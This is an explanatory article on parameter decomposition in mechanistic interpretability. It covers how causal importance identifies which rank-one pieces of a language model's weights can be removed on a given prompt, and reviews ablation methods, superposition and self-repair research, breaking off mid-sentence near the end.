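# Causal importance of weight components on a prompt, and removing knowledge from a language model's weights

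## Weights, prompts and the pieces of a weight matrix

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word or word fragment. What it computes depends on its weights, or parameters, which are millions to trillions of numbers set during training and fixed afterward. These numbers store everything the model retains from its training text, from comma rules to the capitals of countries. Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that split the weights into small pieces which add up to the original, with the aim of having each piece do one job. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's outputs by the computations inside it.

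Processing a single prompt requires very little of what a model's weights store. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a plain-language explanation of the company's 2026 research, uses the fact that Paris is the capital of France as an example. If a model's weights encode this fact, Goodfire expects that one could remove it while the model processes an unrelated prompt, such as one about a recipe, without changing the output. The example is an illustration, not an experimental result. Testing the idea requires a way to identify which part of the weights encodes the fact and a measure of how much the output has changed. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that supplies both.

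### From a prompt to a prediction

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A token position is a token's place in the sequence. At each position the model holds a list of numbers, called the activation vector, which depends on the prompt. In the model used for most of the evidence here, the list has 768 entries.

A weight matrix is a rectangular grid of weights that turns one vector into another. Each number in the output is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the input, with the weights taken from one row of the matrix. If *a* is the input vector and W the matrix, the output is W*a*. The same matrix acts at every token position, each time on a different vector.

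Most current language models are transformers, which stack these matrices in layers. Each layer begins with attention, which moves information between positions. A query matrix and a key matrix each produce a vector at every position, and the better the query at one position matches the key at an earlier one, the more information the later position takes from the earlier. The value matrix determines what information it takes, and the output matrix turns the result back into a vector of the original width. Attention runs in parallel units called attention heads, each with its own slice of the four matrices. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. An up-projection matrix expands the vector, a fixed nonlinear function acts on each entry of the expanded vector (each entry is a neuron), and a down-projection matrix shrinks it again. Attention and the MLP each add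 their result to a running vector that goes on to the next layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

A removal from the weights would show up in those probabilities. Bushnaq and colleagues compare the output before and after using the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For an original distribution P and an altered one Q, it is the sum over all tokens of P × ln(P/Q), and it equals 0 only when the two are identical. For example, if a vocabulary had just two tokens, the original model might give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence would be about 0.04 if a removal shifted these to 0.8 and 0.2, and about 0.37 if it shifted them to 0.5 each.

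### Rank-one pieces

The smallest useful piece of a matrix is a rank-one matrix, which one builds from just two vectors. Bushnaq and colleagues call such a piece a subcomponent and write each weight matrix as a sum of them:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

U_cV_cᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*-th number of U_c times the *j*-th number of V_c. Multiplying this piece by an activation vector *a* gives (V_c · *a*) U_c. The dot product V_c · *a* measures how much of the direction V_c the activation vector contains, and the piece adds that amount of U_c to the output, so V_c is the read direction and U_c is the write direction.

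If V = (1, 0, −1) and U = (4, 1), the input (3, 5, 1) has a dot product of 2 with V, so the piece contributes (8, 2). The input (2, 5, 2) has a dot product of 0 with V, so the piece contributes nothing, and deleting it for that input would not change the matrix's output. If the Paris fact were a single piece of this kind, and its read direction were absent from the activations on a recipe, removing it there would not change the matrix's output either. With real activations, the dot product is usually small but not zero.

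The equation alone doesn't determine the pieces, because any matrix of rank two or more can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways. The standard choice in linear algebra is the singular value decomposition, whose pieces have mutually perpendicular read directions and mutually perpendicular write directions. Bushnaq and colleagues liken their method to it, but they choose pieces by their effect on the model's final output and allow more pieces than the matrix's rank.

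### Why more pieces than the rank

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one pieces that can add up to it, and it never exceeds the number of rows or the number of columns. A matrix that takes in 768 numbers and puts out 3,072 therefore needs at most 768 pieces. Superposition is the reason for allowing more. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature is some property of the input, such as "is written in French". In the simplest models of superposition, an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so any further features must overlap with others. Measuring one feature along its direction then also picks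 up a little of the features that overlap with it, which is called interference.

Interference is tolerable when features are rare, since overlapping features seldom occur together. Shi and colleagues give the extreme case of two features stored in a single dimension, the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one. A decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly as the features become rarer, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

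A toy network in Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* illustrates this for weights. The network compresses five rarely active input features into a two-dimensional space. Its matrix has a rank of at most 2, so two pieces would reproduce it exactly. But each piece would generally handle part of several features, so the network would need both on almost every input. Given 20 pieces, the decomposition method used five, one per feature, and shrank the other fifteen to nearly zero. When only one feature is present, the pieces for the other four can be removed.

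It is harder to establish how heavily large language models depend on superposition, because researchers know the features of a toy network in advance but not those of a trained language model. As Shi and colleagues stress, they have to estimate a language model's features from its activations or weights, and different estimation methods support claims of different strength.

### Why not neurons or attention heads

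Splitting a transformer into its existing parts, such as neurons, also gives pieces that add up exactly to the original. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, concede that a neuron-by-neuron description would be perfectly accurate, but object that it would be needlessly long and that its units would be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated features. This can happen because of superposition, or because the feature directions, even if they are all perpendicular to one another, may not line up with the neurons. Deleting a polysemantic neuron that carries "Paris" would also delete whatever else it carries.

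Attention heads pose a problem because several may share one job. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, one head in the second layer puts most of its attention, on average, on the immediately preceding token, and other heads in that layer do this to some extent. The researchers traced the behaviour to one piece of the query matrix and one of the key matrix, both with substantial weight in several heads. When they removed that query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, whereas removing most other query pieces made very little difference. This test is better evidence of shared work than the fact that none of the layer's query or key pieces lies wholly within one head. As the researchers acknowledge, that fact alone is weak evidence, because a piece can have weight in a head without doing work there.

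Not all researchers accept the case against neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues mention work in which the research group Transluce argues that neurons give a more concise description than the field had assumed.

A fact may also span more than one rank-one piece. Braun and colleagues imagine a network in which "The sky is blue" is spread over many neurons in several layers. They argue that a single vector in parameter space, where each of the model's weights is one coordinate, would still implement it. In later terminology, that vector is a component, a group of subcomponents that work together and may come from different matrices. If the knowledge about Paris can be separated at all, it would probably take this form. Bushnaq and colleagues have a procedure for grouping subcomponents into components, but rarely used it because they found individual subcomponents interpretable enough.

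### Four requirements and a remainder

Since so many sums are possible, everything depends on what one demands of the pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues demand four things.

The pieces must add up to the model's weights; otherwise they might describe a different network that happens to give the same answers. They should also be minimal, meaning that as few as possible matter on any one input. Roughly, a piece matters if removing it changes the output, and its causal importance measures this as a number from 0 to 1 at each token position. Mechanistic faithfulness, the strictest requirement, means that every set of pieces that includes the important ones must reproduce the model's output, whichever unimportant ones it also includes. Finally, each piece should be simple, because otherwise one could treat the whole model as a single piece and meet the other three requirements without learning anything.

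Restricting pieces to rank one helps keep them simple, but one piece can still combine two unrelated mechanisms. If the mechanisms share a write direction U, their sum UV₁ᵀ + UV₂ᵀ equals U(V₁ + V₂)ᵀ, which also has rank one. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some of their decompositions, where a piece did one job when its dot product with the activations was strongly positive and an unrelated job when it was strongly negative. They therefore added a training penalty that favours splitting a frequently needed piece into several rarer ones. They acknowledge that this penalty is a proxy and that they know of no general measure of a piece's simplicity. They also acknowledge that calling the resulting pieces the network's real mechanisms assumes that a network of this kind has real mechanisms.

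In practice the learned pieces never add up to the weights exactly. The authors close the gap with a remainder term for each matrix:

Δ = W − (U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …)

Adding Δ to the pieces makes the sum exact by definition. But Δ can have any rank, so it could contain a good deal of unexplained computation. To guard against this, training penalizes the size of Δ, and the method always assigns it a causal importance of 0, so the removal tests treat it as unnecessary. At the end of training, the mean squared entry of Δ was 0.0000024.

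Leaving Δ out and keeping every other piece raised the model's average prediction error (its cross-entropy loss on held-out text) from 2.71 to 2.72. Language models improve only slightly late in training, and the original model had already reached 2.72 after about 82 percent of its training. The other pieces therefore account for nearly all of the model's performance, but the small remainder took a lot of computation to learn.

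### Three methods and one small language model

The procedure is the third in a series. Braun and colleagues introduced the first, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in early 2025. It made every piece as large as the whole network and used gradients to estimate which pieces mattered on an input. APD required a lot of compute and was delicate, and they tried it only on toy networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced the second method, SPD, in the middle of that year. SPD uses rank-one pieces and trains a predictor of which ones can be randomly removed without harm. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the 2026 method, adds a search for the most damaging combinations of removals and the penalty against pieces that serve two functions. It is the first of the three that its developers applied to a whole language model.

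That model is small. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it themselves on part of the Pile, a large public collection of English text and code. It has four layers, six attention heads per layer and about 67 million weights, and it handles at most 512 tokens at a time. More than half of the weights belong to the table that converts tokens to vectors and back, which the authors left alone. They decomposed the remaining 28 million or so, which form 24 matrices, six in each layer. Before training they had to fix how many pieces each matrix could have:

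| Matrix (one of each per layer) | Numbers in and out | Highest possible rank | Pieces allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query | 768 to 768 | 768 | 512 |
| Key | 768 to 768 | 768 | 512 |
| Value | 768 to 768 | 768 | 1,024 |
| Attention output | 768 to 768 | 768 | 1,024 |
| MLP up-projection | 768 to 3,072 | 768 | 3,072 |
| MLP down-projection | 3,072 to 768 | 768 | 3,584 |

The query and key matrices have fewer pieces than their maximum possible rank, so if one of them has full rank, Δ has to contain part of that matrix. The other matrices have more pieces than their maximum possible rank, in at least one case more than four times as many.

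The allowance across all four layers is 38,912 pieces. Only 9,972 of them had an average causal importance above one in a million, the paper's threshold for counting a piece as alive. That is about 415 per matrix, against a possible rank of 768. Individual matrices may well have more live pieces than their rank, but on average this model did not use the extra pieces provided to allow for superposition.

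## What it means for a piece to be unimportant on a prompt

Bushnaq and colleagues assign each piece a causal importance between 0 and 1 at each token position. If a piece has an importance of 0, one can remove it at that position, wholly or partly, alone or together with any of the other pieces whose importance is 0, and the model's output stays the same. If a piece has an importance of 1, it has to stay in full.

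The words "any selection" make this definition demanding, because the condition on the output must hold for every choice of which unimportant pieces to remove. With 20 unimportant pieces, there are 2²⁰ choices, just over a million, if each piece is either deleted or kept, and infinitely many if pieces can also be shrunk. It would be much easier to remove all the unimportant pieces together and check the output once.

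### The condition in symbols

Suppose a piece has importance *g* at some position. A removal test multiplies the piece by a mask *m*, where

m = g + (1 − g) × r

and *r* can be any number from 0 to 1. If *g* is 1, the mask is always 1 and the piece stays whole. If *g* is 0, the mask equals *r*, so it can take any value from 0 (complete removal) to 1 (no removal). Values in between permit partial removal. Bushnaq and colleagues, who introduced this condition with SPD, give the example of an importance of 0.95, which means that one can shrink the piece by up to five percent or leave it alone.

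The masked pieces add up to a new matrix:

W′ = m₁U₁V₁ᵀ + m₂U₂V₂ᵀ + m₃U₃V₃ᵀ + …

The remainder Δ also gets a mask, with an importance of 0. For every possible choice of the *r* values, the model must produce approximately its original output when W′ replaces W.

Each token position has its own masks, so during a test the model in effect runs with different weights at different tokens. The output must match at all positions, including those after the removal. A piece can therefore be important at one position even if only a later prediction needs it, because attention may carry its result forward. In "The capital of France is", the pieces that retrieve "Paris" might act at "France", although the model predicts "Paris" only at "is".

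More than one set of values for *g* can meet the condition. Setting every importance to 1 would meet it almost trivially, since only Δ could then vary. The method therefore looks for the smallest values that still meet the condition. It must find them for all the pieces together, because how freely one piece can be removed depends on which others might be removed with it.

### A matrix that stores two facts

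For example, a matrix with two inputs and two outputs can store two facts. Fact 1 has the read direction (1, 0) and the write direction (3, 1), and fact 2 has the read direction (0, 1) and the write direction (−2, 4). The two pieces add up to a matrix with the rows (3, −2) and (1, 4).

Suppose a prompt needs only fact 1 and produces the activation vector (1, 0). The full matrix turns this into (3, 1). Without fact 2, the matrix has the rows (3, 0) and (1, 0), and its output is still (3, 1). Keeping 30 percent of fact 2 doesn't change the output either. Fact 2 therefore has an importance of 0 on this prompt, while fact 1 has an importance of 1 if the rest of the model relies on this output. On a prompt that produces (0, 1), the importances are swapped. Each fact can be removed on some prompt, but permanently deleting either would damage the model.

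The example is unusually simple because the read directions are perpendicular, whereas in superposition they overlap. If fact 2's read direction is (0.1, 0.995) instead, its dot product with the input (1, 0) is 0.1, so fact 2 adds (−0.2, 0.4), a tenth of its write vector, to the output. The full matrix then outputs (2.8, 1.4), and deleting fact 2 changes the output to (3, 1).

Whether this change matters depends on the rest of the model. Suppose, for simplicity, that the vocabulary has two tokens and the two numbers are their logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities. The full matrix gives the first token a probability of 0.80, and the matrix without fact 2 gives it 0.88, a KL divergence of about 0.025. If we accept a divergence of up to 0.03, fact 2 is unimportant. If the limit is 0.01 and we leave fact 1 whole, we can remove only about 60 percent of fact 2, so its importance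 is about 0.4.

"Approximately" in the definition therefore leaves open how much the output may change. In practice, the limit depends on how heavily training penalizes importance compared with errors in the output, and nobody sets it directly. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of pieces range continuously from small to large, whereas their causal importance network mostly sorts pieces into two classes. They suggest that a future version could predict, for each piece, how much error one would have to accept to drop it.

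Overlap is a bigger problem when there are many unneeded facts. Suppose 100 of them each shift one logit by 0.02, half of them up and half down. Removing all 100 changes nothing, and removing a random selection typically shifts the logit by about 0.1. But removing only the 50 that push it up lowers it by 1. Taken literally, "any selection" would make many of these facts important, even though the model hardly uses them. Bushnaq and colleagues consider that too strict. They concede that such inactive circuitry is slightly involved in the output, but they prefer a short description that leaves it out and holds for nearly every removal anyone would actually perform.

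### Activation, gradients and averages

A piece can respond strongly to a prompt and still be unimportant on it. Bushnaq and colleagues measure the response separately, as the piece's activation:

activation = ‖U‖ × (V · a)

The formula includes ‖U‖, the length of the write vector, because doubling V and halving U doubles the dot product without changing the piece. On the prompt that needs fact 1, the activation is about 0.45 for the tilted fact 2 and about 3.2 for fact 1.

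A piece's causal importance depends on the computation that follows its matrix as well as on its activation there. Suppose one piece adds 5 to the input of a neuron, another adds −9, and the neuron outputs 0 whenever its input is negative. The neuron outputs 0 whether it receives −4 with the +5 piece or −9 without it, so that piece has an importance of 0 despite its strong activation. The −9 piece has to keep at least five-ninths of its strength, because otherwise the neuron would switch on when the +5 piece is left whole. Its importance is therefore 5/9, as long as later layers use the neuron. This fraction does not come from tolerating error in the output.

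Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives an example of the same pattern, borrowed from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who notices it, ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Mueller warns that methods which keep only the parts that change the output can leave out steps needed to understand how a network builds its intermediate results. This is a limitation of causal importance as an account of how the model works, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know which weights the output can do without. Bushnaq and colleagues use activation alongside importance in their circuit analyses.

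Another way to estimate a piece's influence is gradient attribution, which calculates how fast the output would change if the piece shrank by a tiny amount, then extrapolates to its complete removal. APD used this method because it takes little compute. It needs one forward pass, plus one backward pass for each number in the output, whereas an exact answer would need a separate run of the model for every combination of removals. However, the extrapolation can be wrong because it assumes that the output changes linearly as the piece shrinks.

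Attention often breaks this assumption. Suppose a piece of the query matrix makes one earlier token's score 10 points higher than that of the only other token. The softmax, the function that turns scores into shares of attention, gives the leading token more than 99.99 percent. Shrinking the piece slightly has almost no effect, and the gradient predicts that removing it would lower the token's share by about 0.0005. Removing it leaves the two tokens tied, so the share falls by 0.5, about a thousand times the predicted amount. Braun and colleagues named this kind of failure as one possible reason for APD's fragility. Causal importance avoids it because the condition covers the whole range down to complete removal. Bushnaq and colleagues still use gradients to trace how information flows between pieces, and acknowledge that this has the same weakness.

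Importance can also mean an average over many prompts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson) defines a component's importance for a task as the average loss that disabling it adds on that task's prompts. Such averages suit pruning, which permanently deletes parts of a network to make it smaller, but they hide effects that are large but rare. For example, removing one piece might raise the KL divergence by 5 at one position in 10,000 and have no effect anywhere else. Its average effect would be 0.0005, the same as that of a piece whose removal raises the divergence by 0.0005 at every position. Only the first piece might hold a fact worth keeping. Its causal importance would be high at that one position and 0 elsewhere, while the second piece's would be near 0 throughout.

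Some earlier work also masked weights, but learned a fixed mask for each task. Braun and colleagues point out that this requires researchers to choose a task in advance and collect data for it. Each mask also specifies one particular ablation, and Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that the resulting subnetworks would still work under others, such as removing the supposedly unneeded weights only partly.

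### Deleting one thing at a time

The most familiar way to test whether something is a cause is to remove it and see whether the effect disappears. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1973 that an event E causally depends on an event C if E would occur with C and would not occur without it. According to Mueller, interpretability researchers mostly take this idea for granted when they ablate one neuron or attention head at a time.

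The one-at-a-time test fails when two causes are each sufficient for the effect. Mueller illustrates this with another of Hall's examples, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so by this test neither rock broke it. Mueller concludes that researchers who ablate components one at a time will systematically miss redundant ones.

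Two small examples show where causal importance agrees with the one-at-a-time test and where it doesn't. In the cancelling pair, one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. In the backup pair, the pieces contribute *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 to an output of min(1, *a* + *b*).

| Pieces kept | Cancelling pair: change to the logit | Backup pair: output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 0 | 1 |
| Only the first | +3 | 1 |
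| Only the second | −3 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Removing just one of the cancelling pieces has a large effect, but a researcher who removed both together would see no change and might call both unimportant. If the model had only two possible tokens and they were otherwise tied, removing one piece would move the probability of the first token from 0.5 to about 0.95 or about 0.05, depending on which piece was removed. With masks m₁ and m₂, the logit changes by 3 × (m₁ − m₂), which is 0 only when the masks are equal. If either piece could be shrunk at all, the masks could differ, so both pieces have an importance of 1. Bushnaq and colleagues use such a pair to explain why they require every combination of removals and not just the joint one.

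Two pieces whose contributions cancel can each count as important, even though together they have no effect, because they are masked separately. If they were grouped into a single component with one mask, their contributions would cancel at every mask setting and the component would have an importance of 0. A piece's causal importance can therefore depend on how the weights are divided. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that testing subcomponents individually is stricter than testing the components they belong to, and that they don't know whether this causes substantial problems.

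Testing the backup pair one piece at a time finds both pieces unimportant. But their causal importances cannot both be 0, because then removing both together would be allowed, and the output would fall to 0. To keep the output at 1, the masks must always add up to at least 1, so the importances must too. Importances of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 each all satisfy this, and the definition does not determine which of these splits to use.

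Training narrows the options somewhat by penalizing the sum of all the importances, each raised to a power that VPD lowers to 0.4 by the end. At that power, one piece with an importance of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while two pieces at 0.5 add about 1.5 in total, so keeping one piece whole gives a lower penalty. The penalty is the same whichever piece is kept, so for two exactly equivalent pieces, something incidental, such as the random starting values, would presumably decide.

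A piece can have an importance of 1 even if removing it wouldn't change the output. If the first backup piece were removed, the second would take over and the output would stay at 1. Bushnaq and colleagues accept this in the SPD paper, where they call causal importance "related but not identical" to causal dependence because of self-repair, in which a network compensates for an ablated part and produces its usual output anyway. Conversely, an importance of 0 for the second piece means that the model can do without it as long as the first stays, not that it lacks the knowledge. Someone trying to erase a fact would have to remove both.

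It is unclear how often language models contain pairs like this. In 2024, Mueller noted that nobody had yet shown simultaneous, fully redundant causes in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so removing either component has a measurable effect. Researchers had already documented a related arrangement, which philosophers call preemption. In the rock example, Suzy's rock would break the bottle first, but Billy's would have broken it if she had missed. Mueller considers such backups easier to find, because one can remove the components already identified and see whether others begin to matter. Simultaneous causes offer no such starting point, so one may have to search over sets of components.

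### What takes the place of a removed piece

Ablating a piece of the weights means scaling it toward zero. Most ablation experiments instead change activations, so the experimenter has to choose a replacement for the original value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the average over many prompts, and resample ablation uses the value from another prompt drawn at random. Counterfactual ablation uses the value from a matched prompt that differs only in the relevant detail, so it works only for tasks where one can construct such a prompt. Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant does the least damage on average. They find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

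These choices matter because a replacement deletes the information the component carried about the prompt and may also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The inserted value might make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it might conflict with the other activations and produce a combination that never occurred in training. Even an average can produce such a combination. Mueller repeats an example in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their mean is at the centre, where the activations never are.

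Li and Janson measured the difference on the language model GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They disabled attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 33 percent of the damage under mean ablation, 18 percent of that under resampling and 11 percent of that under zero ablation. Since all four methods remove everything the component conveys about the prompt, Li and Janson attribute the excess damage to spoofing. By this estimate, nearly nine-tenths of the harm from zeroing a typical component came from the inserted zero rather than the lost information. The method also affected how components ranked: the rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.91 for optimal ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

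Multiplying a rank-one piece by a mask has exactly the same effect as multiplying its dot product V · a by that mask, so removing the piece completely is a zero ablation of its activation. Bushnaq and colleagues write that their method avoids the need to choose a baseline in activation space, because it operates on parameters. The experimenter doesn't have to pick a replacement value, but the method still uses zero as its baseline.

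A piece can be important on a prompt even if it does nearly the same thing on every prompt. Suppose its dot product with the activations always lies between 4.9 and 5.1. The dot product then conveys very little about the prompt, and replacing it with its mean of 5 would barely affect the output. But deleting the piece also removes its constant contribution of about 5U, on which later layers may depend, so the piece could have an importance of 1 at every position. That value would mislead someone who wanted to know what information the piece carries, but it is the right answer for someone asking whether the model can do without these weights.

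Zero may also suit these pieces better than it suits attention heads. Mueller considers zero ablation generally unprincipled but makes an exception for units whose normal value is 0. Parameter decomposition pushes its pieces toward this condition, since training rewards pieces that can be scaled to zero on most inputs without harm. The heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small were not trained to be removable in this way, so the large excess that Li and Janson found may not carry over. Braun and colleagues give a more basic argument for zero as the endpoint, which is that an all-zero weight vector is a mechanism that does nothing.

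Spoofing is still possible, because shrinking many pieces by different amounts can produce activations that the model never encountered in training, and these alone may change the output. A high importance can therefore reflect disruption as well as lost knowledge, so the method may keep a piece that a less disruptive replacement would have shown to be unnecessary. An importance of 0 is harder to obtain, because the output has to stay the same despite the disruption.

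## Why removable pieces should exist in a language model

Nothing in the definition of causal importance guarantees that any piece will score 0. A network could use all of its weights on every input, and then every piece would have to stay. Goodfire expects otherwise because language models contain "a vast amount of unrelated complexity". That short phrase stands in for an argument with four premises:

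1. A model stores far more than any one prompt uses.
2. What a prompt doesn't use has little effect on the output there.
3. The weights are a sum of pieces that keep the used and unused parts separate.
4. Training can find those pieces.

Bushnaq and colleagues assume without proof that a typical network uses only some of its mechanisms on a given input, or at least uses them to different degrees. They point out that without such modularity, nobody could decompose a network into functional units. This is a reason to hope that networks are modular, but it isn't evidence that they are, so it helps to look at research that doesn't rely on parameter decomposition.

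### How much the weights store

Researchers measure how much a model can store by training it on data whose information content they know and calculating how many bits it retains. Allen-Zhu and Li used synthetic facts and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times, according to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026). Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random data in *How much do language models memorize?* and found about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits for transformers trained on random labels. For factual knowledge, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits.

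Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with 67 million parameters. Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, it could store about 54 million bits. The longest prompt it accepts is 512 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, which contains at most 8,000 bits. The weights can therefore store more than 6,000 times as much information as a prompt can contain.

These capacities are upper limits, though, measured on artificial data. Much of that data is random, so its items have little or no relation to one another. Real text has recurring patterns, and the frequent ones are useful on many prompts. Morris and colleagues found that models memorize until they reach capacity, then retain less about the particular dataset and begin to generalize. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed was trained on about 52 billion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could retain less than 0.005 bits per token.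 It presumably holds fewer isolated facts and more general rules than a larger model would, so its contents may be less "unrelated" than the Paris example suggests.

We also can't infer from a model's capacity how much of its stored information it uses on a prompt. In a good cipher, the encryption of a single word depends on every bit of the key. Similarly, every weight in a network could in principle affect every prediction.

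### What stays idle on a prompt

According to Bushnaq and colleagues, weights can have no effect on how the model processes an input if their read directions are perpendicular to the activations, as shown earlier, or if the neuron they feed stays off.

The second case is easiest to see with a ReLU, an activation function that outputs 0 for any negative input and leaves positive inputs unchanged. In a model with 768-entry activation vectors, each MLP neuron has 768 incoming weights in the up-projection matrix and 768 outgoing weights in the down-projection matrix. When the neuron outputs 0, deleting its outgoing weights changes nothing, because they only multiply that 0. Deleting all the incoming weights is also harmless, because the neuron's input becomes 0 and it still outputs 0. So when a neuron is off, all 1,536 of its weights can be deleted without effect. Deleting only some of the incoming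 weights could switch the neuron on, as in the earlier example of the +5 and −9 pieces.

*BitSparse* (2026) reports how often MLP activations are exactly zero in two models that use a squared ReLU. In a transformer with 162 million parameters, about half of the activations were zero at the start of training, and the share rose quickly to 82 percent. In Nemotron-H, a model with 8 billion parameters that combines attention with other kinds of layers, the average was 93 percent, and it stayed above 91 percent in each of 256 batches of test data. Random weights would produce about half by chance, so training appears to have produced the rest. But these averages don't show whether different neurons are off on different prompts. The argument depends on neurons being useful on some prompts and inactive on others, so neurons that are off on every prompt don't support it.

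Many current language models use smoother activation functions that rarely output exactly 0. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed uses one called GELU, which turns an input of −1 into about −0.16 and an input of −3 into about −0.004. A neuron that is "off" is therefore usually only nearly off, so we need to know how much zeroing the model tolerates. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) examined this in the MLP layers of several model families and found that the potential for sparsity grows with model size. If the same holds for pieces of the weights, removable pieces should be hard to find in a 67-million-parameter model, and larger models should have more of them.

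All of these measurements concern MLP layers. Attention matrices make up a third of the weights that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, and the case for idle weights in those matrices is weaker.

Pruning results give only weak support for the idea that weights needed on one prompt are idle on another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) cites 2019 work in which Michel and colleagues removed individual attention heads without a significant loss in performance. In 2016, Veit and colleagues similarly removed layers from trained image classifiers and found that the layers often didn't depend on one another. But a model may perform well without a head because the head is useless on every prompt, or because another head does the same job.

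### Irrelevant content and duplicated content

People use "redundant" both for content that a prompt doesn't need and for content that a model holds more than once. Knowledge about Paris is irrelevant to a recipe, and this kind of irrelevance makes removable pieces possible. If the model has two mechanisms that can each produce "Paris", this duplication makes it harder to tell what is important.

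The two kinds of redundancy matter on different prompts. On the recipe prompt, both mechanisms for "Paris" are inactive, so both can be removed. On "The capital of France is", either can be removed but not both, as with the backup pair described earlier. Removable pieces can therefore exist despite duplication, but duplication affects how to interpret an importance of 0 on a prompt that needs the knowledge.

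Duplication is one possible reason for self-repair. Researchers have measured self-repair in several ways since 2023 and found that much of it may not involve spare copies.

### Experiments on self-repair

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. It measured the importance of each layer in two ways on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The direct effect is how much a layer's own output raises the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers recompute their outputs.

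For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though the replacement also disturbs every later layer that uses the output. In one example, removing the output of attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. Late MLP layers, which often lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Dropout therefore can't be the general explanation for such behaviour, although earlier researchers had suspected it was the cause.

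Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads instead of whole layers, in models of several sizes and families, and used general text rather than factual prompts. Their main experiment covered a million tokens of the Pile, the dataset on which Bushnaq and colleagues later trained their model. They calculated self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit that was not lost when they removed the head. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

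Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average. It also varied greatly from token to token, and removing a head sometimes raised the correct token's logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation and identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

The first is normalization, in which the model divides the running vector by a number proportional to its length before converting it into logits. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the division scales up everything that remains. If this adds 2 percent to a logit of 15, the logit gains 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalization offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head matters most, though they treat this number as a rough indication. How often the vector shortens depends on the type of ablation. For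 one head in a small model, it shortened on 91 percent of such tokens when they replaced the head's output with one from other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero.

This matters for parameter decomposition, which also uses zero as its baseline. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed uses RMSNorm, and the same reasoning applies to this form of normalization. Normalization amplifies what remains after a piece is removed, so some pieces could be removable even though the model uses them on the prompt.

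Rushing and Nanda call the other mechanism anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. No spare copy has taken over, although the smaller drop looks like repair. Removing only the later component would raise the logit by 0.7, so testing components one at a time would reveal its role but would miss a true backup. In the language model Llama-7B, the most active neuron of this kind made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases.

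Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent self-repair in general works much like this. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed this signal in steps rather than only deleting it, moving it from its normal value through a neutral midpoint to its value for the opposite verdict. At each step, they measured how 81 neurons and other directions further along responded.

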